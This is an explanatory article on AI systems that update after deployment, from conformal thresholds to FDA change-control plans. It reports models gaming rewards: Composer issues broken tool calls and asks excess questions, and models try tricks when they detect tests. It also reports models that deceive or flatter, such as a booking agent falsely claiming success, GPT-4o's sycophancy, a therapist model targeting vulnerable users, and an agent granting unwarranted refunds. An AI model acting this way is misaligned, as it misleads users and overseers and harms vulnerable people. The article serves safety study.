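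Yet they also cite a 2022 study by Steinparz and colleagues in which two standard reinforcement learning methods, Deep Q-Network and Proximal Policy Optimization, failed to adapt to severe shifts. Proximal Policy Optimization did better when it actively explored the changed surroundings, but exploring means trying actions with unknown results, which is most dangerous during the events that most require learning. For example, a phone network that experiments during an earthquake could cut off rescuers.

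### A challenger that must pass tests

One compromise is to let the system keep learning in the background but use each update only after testing it. The model in use is called the champion, and each updated candidate is a challenger. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) tried this on data from an experimental loop with the main components of a pressurised-water reactor. The model uses the last 60 seconds of readings to predict 77 temperatures, pressures, flows and similar quantities for the next ten seconds.

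The researchers trained the first champion on about 8,400 seconds of normal operation, power reductions and simulated blackouts. They then ran it on two recordings unlike any of these. In one, they had added a heat pipe that changed how the loop cooled, and in the other, the power and flow followed an unfamiliar schedule.

1. *Watch.* An average error of 5 or more counts as a warning, and 8 or more as critical.
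2. *Train.* Four warnings in a row can trigger a small update to the champion. Two critical errors in a row, or eight warnings with other evidence of a shift, can trigger the training of challengers on the original data and everything recorded since.
3. *Compare.* The challenger competes with the champion on recent readings and replayed old ones.
4. *Promote.* The challenger takes over only if it lowers the average error by at least 0.02 and does no worse on several other measures, including the largest errors and the share of warnings.
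5. *Roll back.* The last stable champion returns if the new one produces invalid numbers or too many physically implausible predictions.

In some versions, language models diagnosed the errors and recommended what to train, but fixed rules always had the final decision.

| Version | Average error | Share of predictions at warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen champion | 7.06 | 56.8% |
| Regular background retraining | 6.96 | 54.1% |
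| Fixed rules only | 6.54 | 46.4% |
| Background retraining with five language-model roles reviewing every step | 5.72 | 35.8% |

The last version reduced the error by 19%. The comparison used only six runs (two recordings, each with three random starts), but the evidence that gated adaptation beat the frozen model is fairly good. The evidence that the language models improved on fixed rules is weak because the uncertainty ranges of the adaptive versions overlap. Over a third of predictions were still at warning level.

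Replay seems to have prevented catastrophic forgetting. On the original data, the average error fell from 2.91 for the first champion to 1.96 for the final ones, though some individual measurements got worse. But the challengers had kept training on these same data, so the result only shows that they stayed accurate on examples that were replayed. A stricter test would have used a recording of old conditions that was left out of the replay.

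### When the event has happened only once

The heat pipe changed the loop for the whole recording, so the system had plenty of time to collect examples. A brief event would be much harder to learn from. If it causes a large error in only one prediction window, neither trigger fires, because both need several bad windows in a row. If it lasts just long enough to start training, it may be over before the challenger is ready. The system then compares the challenger with the champion on two new windows of ordinary operation, which contain no data from the event.

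Replaying the event does not solve this, because the gate relies largely on averages. Suppose it tests a challenger on the 8,343 original windows plus one window of the event. The challenger reduces the error on the event from 40 to 20 and matches the champion on the rest. The average error falls by 20/8,344, or 0.0024, which is far below the required 0.02, so the gate rejects the challenger despite the large improvement on the event. The event would have to fill about eight windows for this improvement to be enough.

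A challenger can also lower the average error while doing worse on the event. Doubling the error on the event from 20 to 40 raises the average by the same 0.0024, which a small improvement on ordinary windows easily outweighs. The check on the largest errors might catch the problem, but not if other bad windows have improved enough to offset it.

The only recording of an event is also hard to use for both training and testing. If the challenger learns from it, success on that recording may just be memorisation, but if engineers save it for the test, the challenger has nothing to learn from. Even a fair test on one event is only a single trial, and a model that fails on half of all similar events would pass it half the time.

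Engineers can do better by treating the rare event separately. They can simulate variations of it, train the model on some and test it on others, and set a separate pass mark for those tests so that a good overall average doesn't hide failures. If nobody understands the event well enough to simulate it, it is safer to leave the weights unchanged and have the system hand control to a person when similar readings appear.

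## Thresholds that adjust themselves after each error

Adaptive conformal inference responds to errors without changing the model's weights. It adjusts a single number that controls how cautious the system's outputs are. Each error makes the outputs more cautious, and each success makes them slightly less so. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method and proved that its error rate approaches a chosen target in the long run for any sequence of data. The model loses nothing it learned in training because its weights stay fixed, and operators can easily log or reset the number.

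### Prediction sets

An ordinary model gives a single answer, such as a forecast that a city will use 500 megawatts of electricity tomorrow. A prediction set is a range or list of answers that should include the true one, such as 460 to 540 megawatts. A set that leaves out the true answer counts as an error. The target error rate is the share of sets that operators will accept being wrong, such as 10%.

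Conformal prediction builds these sets from the model's past errors. It scores every possible answer by how badly it fits the model's forecast, for example by the distance between the two. If 90% of past forecasts were within 40 megawatts of the truth, the set extends 40 megawatts either side of the new forecast. The *level* is the share of past scores beyond this cutoff, here 10%. Lowering the level widens the set, and if the level falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer.

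The ordinary version reaches its target only if the data are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A heatwave breaks this assumption, so 40 megawatts may no longer be enough.

### The update and its guarantee

Adaptive conformal inference changes the level after every prediction:

next level = current level + step size × (target rate − error),

where the error is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, a success raises the level by 0.0005 and an error lowers it by 0.0045. Nine successes cancel one error, so the level holds steady when one set in ten is wrong.

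The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. If a is the starting level and g the step size, then after T steps

final level = a + Tg × (target rate − average error),

which rearranges to

average error − target rate = (a − final level)/(Tg).

The level cannot wander far. Below zero, the set contains every answer, so an error is impossible and the level has to rise. Above one, the set is empty, so an error is certain and the level has to fall. Each move is smaller than g, so the level always stays between −g and 1 + g. The average error therefore differs from the target by at most

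(max(a, 1 − a) + g)/(Tg).

This argument assumes nothing about the data, so the result holds during a market crash, and even if an opponent chooses every outcome to defeat the system. It also holds for a terrible model, which will need very wide prediction sets.

### Drift and rare events

With a target and starting level of 10%, a step size of 0.005 and 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.905/50, or about 1.8 percentage points. The limit on excess errors is tighter because the level cannot fall below −g, so the number of errors can exceed the target number by at most (a + g)/g, or 21, however long the system runs.

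The method also responds to drift fairly quickly at this target. Suppose the error rate at every level doubles, so that a level of 10% now produces 20% errors. On average, the excess over the target halves about every 69 steps. The system makes about a dozen errors in that time, which provide enough information to find the new level.

The same step size works badly with a target of 1 in 10,000.

| | Target 10% | Target 1 in 10,000 |
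|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Level after an error on the first step | 0.0955 | −0.0049 |
| Rise after each success | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |
| Successes needed to cancel one error | 9 | 9,999 |
| Steps spent below zero after that error | None | About 9,800 |
| Bound after 10,000 steps | 1.8 percentage points | 2.0 percentage points |

One error pushes the level below zero, and the system must then output "anything is possible" for about 9,800 steps. The guarantee still holds, with at most two errors in 10,000 steps, but the system meets it by giving no information almost all of the time. The general bound of 2.0 percentage points is 200 times the target.

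A smaller step size can keep the level above zero, but cancelling one error still takes 9,999 successes. Estimating the cutoff for such a low level also takes at least 10,000 past scores. With fewer, the cutoff is just the largest score so far. If drift doubled the error rate to 2 in 10,000, the system would run for 5,000 steps on average before it had an error to react to.

### A test on share prices

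Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would move from day to day. They used 12 stocks, a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, and refitted the forecasting model every day to the previous 1,250 trading days. For comparison, they ran the same forecasts with the level fixed at 10%.

With the adaptive level, the share of correct sets over periods of 500 trading days varied no more than it would if errors occurred independently 10% of the time. Such errors would usually keep the share within about 2.7 percentage points of 90%. With the fixed level, the share strayed much further on some stocks, and the fixed level failed on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

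The crisis suited the method because it lasted for months and produced many daily errors to learn from. A one-day crash would have ended before the level changed. The choice of score also mattered. When the researchers stopped dividing each forecasting error by the size of the forecast, coverage swung much more widely, even with the adaptive level.

### Reacting sooner

A large step size adjusts the threshold faster but makes the prediction sets unstable. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, presents a method that adapts to changes in the size of the shift, so operators do not need to know that size beforehand.

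*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) presents a three-part method that draws on the controllers engineers use to hold a machine at a set speed or temperature.

- The first moves the cutoff itself, in megawatts for example, rather than the level.
- The second adds a correction based on the running total of past errors, which grows sharply when the total is far from its target.
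- The third uses another model to predict the next score, so that the set can widen before an error occurs.

The new method was tested on four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a target of 80% correct. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the official forecast's sets were correct 20% of the time, and the new method's sets were correct 70% of the time. The improvement came from the method's third part, which had learned from similar mistakes in other states. That part can't help with an event that has no precursor, and it can make the sets worse when the scores follow no pattern.

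Moving the cutoff directly avoids the jump to "anything is possible", but the system can then adapt too slowly after a rare event. With a step size of 10 megawatts, one error widens the set by less than 10 megawatts on each side. If a freak storm put the true value 500 megawatts outside the set, it would take more than 50 such errors before the set was wide enough to cover a similar storm.

### Controlling costs instead of counting errors

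A prediction set treats all errors alike, but a robot that misjudges a distant pedestrian has made a harmless mistake. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same update to the cost of each decision. The adjustable number controls how boldly the system acts:

next boldness = current boldness + step size × (target cost − actual cost).

The guarantee now also requires some setting cautious enough to bring the average loss down to the target within a fixed number of steps. Prediction sets always have such a setting, because a set can include every possible outcome, but a robot may not have one.

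The researchers simulated a robot crossing a busy area among pedestrians from a recorded video.

| Controller | Time to cross | Collision | Closest distance to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m |
| Adaptive conformal inference, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | Yes, in all three | 0.08–0.80 m |
| Cost-based, smallest step size | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m |
| Cost-based, three larger step sizes | 16.2–17.4 s | No | 1.12–1.27 m |
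| Always cautious | Never arrived | No | 2.27 m |

One of the three runs with adaptive conformal inference had a step size of zero, so it did not adapt. In the other two, the prediction sets sometimes grew so large that the robot had nowhere to go and stopped, and pedestrians then ran into it. The pedestrians came from a recording and presumably couldn't step aside, so this may exaggerate the danger, but it shows that stopping is not always safe when the prediction sets rule almost nothing out. The results come from a single scene, so they are weak evidence for the cost-based method.

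#### Robots with a backup controller

More recent work uses these updates to decide when a robot should stop pursuing its task. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) starts with a learned estimate of how safe each action is. The system subtracts a margin based on the estimate's recent errors and switches to a safer backup controller if the result is too low. The researchers tested each version on a simulated car in 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

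| Version | Unsafe steps per run | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 50% target | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, 20% target | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The adaptive threshold cut unsafe steps by up to 86% compared with the fixed one, though the car lost most of its usefulness with either. The target applies to errors in the safety estimate, so a 10% target doesn't mean that 10% of steps are unsafe. The same learned estimate determines which steps count as unsafe, so dangers the estimate misses would not appear in the table. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft because it limits how often errors occur but doesn't rule out any particular error.

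Two other papers apply similar updates to robots. *When World Models Lie* (2026) deals with robots whose learned model of the world makes wrong predictions, and *CoCoNav* (2026) adapts the first two parts of the controller described above to navigation in crowds.

#### Language models that decline to answer

A chatbot can become more cautious by saying "I don't know" more often. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes an algorithm that adjusts the confidence a model needs before it answers, using only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. The algorithm differs from adaptive conformal inference, but it also aims for a long-run error rate without making assumptions about the questions.

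The algorithm gets more information from each response by working out what other thresholds would have done. If the model gives an answer with a confidence of 0.8 and the user marks it wrong, every threshold below 0.8 would have let the same mistake through, so the algorithm can update all of them. When the model declines to answer, nobody learns whether its answer would have been right.

In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with GPT-5.4, about 11% of the answers given were wrong, close to the target of 10%. When the model always answered, 19% were wrong. Another language model provided the feedback, so the test did not include careless or dishonest users.

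### Late, missing and false reports

The original update requires feedback after every step on whether the prediction set contained the true answer. This is easy to get with share prices, but a hospital may wait months to learn whether a scan was misread. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and each outcome takes 30 days to confirm, it will make 30,000 more decisions before it can adjust to the first error.

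Two recent papers relax this condition. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses delayed feedback when operators can follow up on only a limited number of past decisions. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) addresses cases where the true outcome is observed only with a fixed probability.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) addresses wrong error reports. The basic guarantee covers only the errors that the system records. If a monitor misses half of all errors, a system with a 10% target will settle at a true error rate of about 20%. With a target of 1 in 10,000, a false report triggers the same 9,800 useless steps as a real error. An attacker who can submit false reports could keep the system permanently out of action.

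### Clusters behind a good average

*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) points out that a long-run average error rate can meet its target even if the chance of an error is far too high at some times and far too low at others. A quiet period makes this worse because each success raises the error rate the system allows. For example, 800 successes in a row can raise it from 10% to 50%. If conditions then change abruptly, the system can make 112 errors in a row before the allowed rate falls below zero. The average error rate over the whole period is still only 12%.

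Developers can limit this by capping the level at its starting value. The sum of the updates still limits excess errors to 21, because a cap can only make the system more cautious. If the level starts at 10%, the longest possible run of errors is then 23. However, the sets may be wider than necessary after conditions improve. The proof would not hold with a lower limit that rules out infinitely wide sets, because it depends on the system being able to include every answer.

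Errors can also cluster in one kind of input. In another of the language-model tests, which mixed two sets of questions and had a 10% target, the error rate was about 5% to 7% on the easier set and 16% to 21% on the harder one. A separate threshold for each subject would help, but each would then be adjusted using fewer errors.

Holding the average error rate very close to its target worsens performance even when conditions are stable. A perfectly calibrated system with a 10% error rate makes about 1,000 errors in 10,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 30. The fixed-step update allows at most 21 errors above the target, so when chance produces too many errors, the system has to become more cautious than it should be. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that this loss of performance is unavoidable if the gap permitted between the average and the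 target after T steps shrinks faster than 1/√T. With a looser limit, a system can satisfy the long-run guarantee and still do about as well on stable data as ordinary conformal prediction.

For some uses, an average is not enough. Khosravi (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, proposes a certificate for a language model inside a single organisation that holds at all steps simultaneously, so the operator doesn't have to wait for a long-run average.

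### The first event

The update happens only after an error, so it cannot prevent the first error on a rare event. It may do little to prevent the second, because the model still makes the same mistake. Lowering the level widens every prediction set, including those for thousands of unrelated inputs, and when the model is confidently wrong, a set may have to be extremely wide to include the truth. Narrowing the operating scope can at least target the conditions where the failure occurred.

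If even one failure would be unacceptable, developers have to choose a cautious enough threshold before release. They can test candidate thresholds on simulated failures, including those that adaptive stress testing finds, and use the best one as the cap. Errors in live use can then make the system more cautious, but a year without errors can't make it less cautious than it was at release.

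## A chatbot trained on its users' approval

A threshold that adjusts after errors depends on someone reporting them. For a chatbot, the easiest reports to collect come from users, who can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. These ratings show whether people liked an answer, which is usually a fair guide to whether it helped them, but people sometimes like answers that harm them. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly on such ratings. It released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the new version was so sycophantic, or eager to please.

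### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate each answer. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user), fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the following week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results from removing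 one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the problem the ratings caused.

Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's fixed tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the model had been trained to earn. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published principles for model behaviour discourage it.

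Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI says the testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a New York Times report that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that this version was too sycophantic. According to that report, the version had won the A/B tests because users came back more often.

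The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI's staff monitored usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

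The flattery was common, which is probably why people noticed it within days. The rare event was a conversation in which the flattery did serious harm. OpenAI found that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, any of which could be dangerous for someone in a crisis. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if the update seriously harmed just one in 10,000, that would be 50,000 people. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people it harmed. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company acknowledged rare cases in which GPT-4o had failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but did not link them to this update.

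### How approval can rise while people are harmed

Suppose a new model is slightly more pleasant for 98% of users. The other 2% are vulnerable, and the model seriously harms them by encouraging bad decisions, but they like it even more than everyone else. The numbers below are invented, and the last row uses an arbitrary scale of benefit and harm.

| | Most users (98%) | Vulnerable users (2%) | Average |
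|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the old model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Approval of the new model | 82% | 95% | 82.3% |
| Real effect of the change | +1 | −100 | −1.02 |

The measured reward rises by 2.3 percentage points, although the change does more harm than good. Training on the ratings alone will therefore push the model further in the same direction. The next ratings then come from conversations with a more flattering model, which completes the feedback loop.

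More honest ratings alone would not fix this. If every vulnerable user noticed the harm and gave a thumbs-down, average approval would be 0.98 × 82%, or 80.4%, still higher than before. Each rating counts the same, whether the answer caused a minor annoyance or serious harm.

The groups at greatest risk may be much smaller than 2%. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people (The Decoder, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*). The estimates are rough and do not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include only about seven people with signs of psychosis or mania, far too few to affect an average.

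### Experiments with simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that this kind of training could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. They had a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to simulated users and collected a positive or negative rating for each conversation. They then retrained the model on the ratings and repeated the process.

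In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by drugs, violence or the like. In another, it tried to book tickets for users with a tool that always failed, which the users couldn't see. When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage the therapy users' destructive impulses and to tell the booking users that their bookings had gone through.

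The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful advice. When only 2% of users did so, the model still learned to recognise them from background details, and it could do this even when their descriptions did not call them gullible. It gave them harmful advice while advising everyone else appropriately. Singling them out earns the highest possible reward because other users would rate the same advice poorly.

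One of two remedies that worked badly was mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so developers could have concluded that it had worked.

The other remedy was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but the therapist model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the second model had let through. The booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid was not clearly better than discarding them.

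Ordinary benchmarks mostly failed to detect the damage. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues found that a language model could recognise the most obvious harm when it read conversations like those used in training, but outside evaluators usually can't see those conversations.

The users were simulated, and the models were small even for 2024 (the largest had 27 billion parameters). The experiments therefore show that approval training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in commercial chatbots. Real vulnerable users may also be harder to identify than the simulated ones, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations has more information about them.

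### What OpenAI promised and what it has reported

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to make several changes.

- Treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.
- Give more weight to hands-on testing by experts.
- Sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- Improve its fixed tests and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
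- Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- Give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

The best evidence of progress comes from sycophancy tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

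The results on real traffic are more persuasive because they cover what people actually ask. However, the system card doesn't state whether the grader that measured these results was also used in training. If it was, the model may partly have learned to satisfy that grader. The average reduction of 69% also doesn't show how much the most vulnerable users benefited.

OpenAI later tested for problems in that group more directly. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that answers falling short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common after OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduces new test sets for such conversations, including one on emotional reliance. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI will also include these subjects in safety tests of future models.

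Other promises are harder to assess. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no details. Outsiders also rarely hear about unreleased models, so they can't easily tell whether the company now holds back models that its expert testers dislike.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

Some AI agents save notes on how they completed past tasks and consult those notes when a similar task comes up. This changes their later behaviour and can make them less safe, even though the weights of the underlying model stay the same.

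In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents experience of harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful ones. All seven models became more likely to carry out harmful requests, both on the web and in a simulated household. To check whether longer prompts caused this, the researchers replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that succeeded.

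| Model | Before | With saved experience | With extra text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes was therefore the main cause. Notes on completed tasks describe how to get things done and contain almost nothing about when to refuse. When the researchers added memories of refusing harmful requests, the agents became safer but completed fewer harmless tasks.

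The loss can be much larger. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent build up a memory of strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming work. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised the rate only to 66.9%.

The same researchers also simulated a customer service agent, which behaved stably for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its rate of unsafe answers had jumped. This was one simulation with ten test questions at each check, so it only illustrates how a single approving customer can change an agent that learns from memory, whereas one rating would barely affect a model trained on millions.

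*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could update their own instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical agents that could not. The updating agents completed 47.2% of the final test tasks, and the fixed agents completed 35.7%. But the updating agents also failed on safety in 43.9% of these tests, while the fixed agents never did.

That contrast exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for tests that the fixed agent passed and the updating agent failed. Across all 3,435 attempts in that search, the updating agents failed 32% of the time and the fixed ones 24%. Even this gap may overstate the difference, since the search kept revising tasks to expose problems in the updating agents.

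Many of the failures came from useful shortcuts that agents applied in the wrong place. For instance, one agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request instead of by default. A monitor that read one model's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. When agents had changed their tools, it caught only 55% of harmful outputs, because the fault could be in the tool's code while the reasoning looked harmless.

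### A coding model updated every five hours

Cursor, the company behind the code-suggestion system Cursor Tab, uses live feedback much more often than OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains Composer, a coding agent, on its users' reactions. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from real sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights and tests the new version for regressions. If the results are good, it releases that version.

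In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether a programmer keeps an edit is probably a better measure of its quality than a thumbs-up, because bad code often fails when someone runs it. But an edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in place for years.

Composer also learned two shortcuts. The first was to issue broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer edits files and runs commands through tool calls, which must be in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so a broken call spared Composer a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

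Composer's second shortcut was to ask the user a question whenever an edit looked risky, since the reward function did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Asking is often sensible, but the reward function did not discourage excessive questions, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. The researchers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are more likely than a simulation to expose such tricks, because people who need working code will complain. This is a good argument when users can recognise a failure, but it is much weaker for flattery, because the person being misled may be the most satisfied customer. Monitoring caught the excessive questions because they changed a metric across all of Composer's traffic, which a harm to one user in 10,000 would not do.

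### What live feedback can reveal

The case for using live feedback is still strong. Cursor's researchers point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so any simulated test contains errors about what people want. Like other models, Composer can sometimes detect when it is being tested. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says it will then try tricks to earn more reward.

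Live use also reveals needs that developers did not know to test for. One of the main lessons OpenAI drew from the GPT-4o incident was how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen less of a year earlier. Developers can't discover such a need by replaying conversations from before it arose.

User feedback probably helped cause the GPT-4o fault and also helped OpenAI find it. Feedback is safer for finding problems than as a training reward. Investigating an unfair thumbs-down wastes a few minutes, but training on a misleading thumbs-up can change how the model treats everyone. For emotional or medical conversations, where approval is least reliable, developers could use ratings only to choose which conversations to review.

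### Making approval training safer

Developers who train on approval need another measure that the model cannot improve by pleasing people. For a booking assistant, they can check whether the ticket exists. For personal advice, they can ask users weeks later how things turned out, or have clinicians review a sample of conversations that includes highly rated ones. These checks are too slow to guide every update, but developers can use them to decide which versions to keep in use.

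How often users return is a poor measure of how useful a chatbot is. OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. But someone who is emotionally dependent on a chatbot may also come back every day.

Developers also need a separate passing threshold for results from vulnerable users. By the rule of three, they need about 300 such users with no serious harm to show that the rate of serious harm in this group is below 1%. If the group makes up 0.07% of all users, a trial of randomly chosen users would need about 430,000 people. Before release, test conversations written with clinicians are more practical, and developers can collect larger samples from live use later. Identifying vulnerable people involves sensitive health information, so developers should limit who can see it. They should also avoid training the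 model on labels that mark users as vulnerable, since this would make it easier to single them out.

Fast rollback limits how many people a bad update reaches, but it can't undo advice that someone has already followed. Rollback also gets harder as updates become more frequent. If a harm takes a week to notice, a model updated every five hours may have gone through more than 30 versions by then, and engineers have to work out which was the last safe one. For an agent that learns from memory, they also need dated copies of its notes and tools. Restoring the original model would not fix the customer service agent, because the lesson about refunds would still be in its memory.

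## Rules for medical and other high-risk systems that change after approval

OpenAI and Cursor decide when a new version is good enough to release, and Waymo could install new driving software without advance approval. Makers of medical devices often have less freedom, because a regulator approves a particular version based on evidence about that version, and any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new application. This works reasonably well for a model that changes every few years, but a model that updated itself after every batch of scans could need thousands of applications a year.

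The United States and the European Union have adopted similar compromises. In both, the maker describes future changes before the first assessment, which covers them along with the device.

### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such a description a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these optional plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change consistent with an approved plan needs no supplementary application if the device remains safe and effective.

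The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. It keeps the three parts from the December 2024 edition.

- *Description of modifications.* The maker lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. For each one, it states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will install them, and whether every device will get the same version.
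- *Modification protocol.* The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
- *Impact assessment.* The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how the changes affect one another, and assesses their combined effect.

If a change fails its tests, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This stops makers from retesting a weak change until it passes by luck.

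The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the previous version and the original. Without the comparison to the original, small losses in performance could accumulate. If every update were allowed to lower a model's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) by two percentage points, five updates could take it from 90% to 80% without failing a test.

#### What may change without a new application

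A plan can cover retraining to improve performance, new sources of the same kind of input, a few new inputs such as the patient's age, and better performance for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The 2024 edition uses hypothetical devices to show what a plan can and cannot cover.

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | Claiming that the model can now predict instability before it starts |
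| Skin lesion software | Adding smartphones whose cameras meet set standards | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at particular hospitals | The same retraining, if the maker has to judge the results against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube checker | Detecting more misplaced tubes, or working with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

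In the ventilator example, the maker made the change it had planned but could not follow the test method in the plan, so the authorisation no longer covered the update. Releasing a significant change outside the plan can make a device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

#### Automatic updates

The FDA does not rule out devices that keep learning. Its staff confirmed in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that the guidance applies to them. They strongly encouraged makers to discuss plans for these devices with the agency before applying. The agency accepts that automatic updates add complexity and suggests that makers limit how far the updates can go.

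The guidance sets no numerical limits for those boundaries. A manufacturer could, for example, let a model adjust its alarm threshold within a fixed range but not change its weights. That would be much easier to test, because engineers could try the whole range before release.

### How many plans exist

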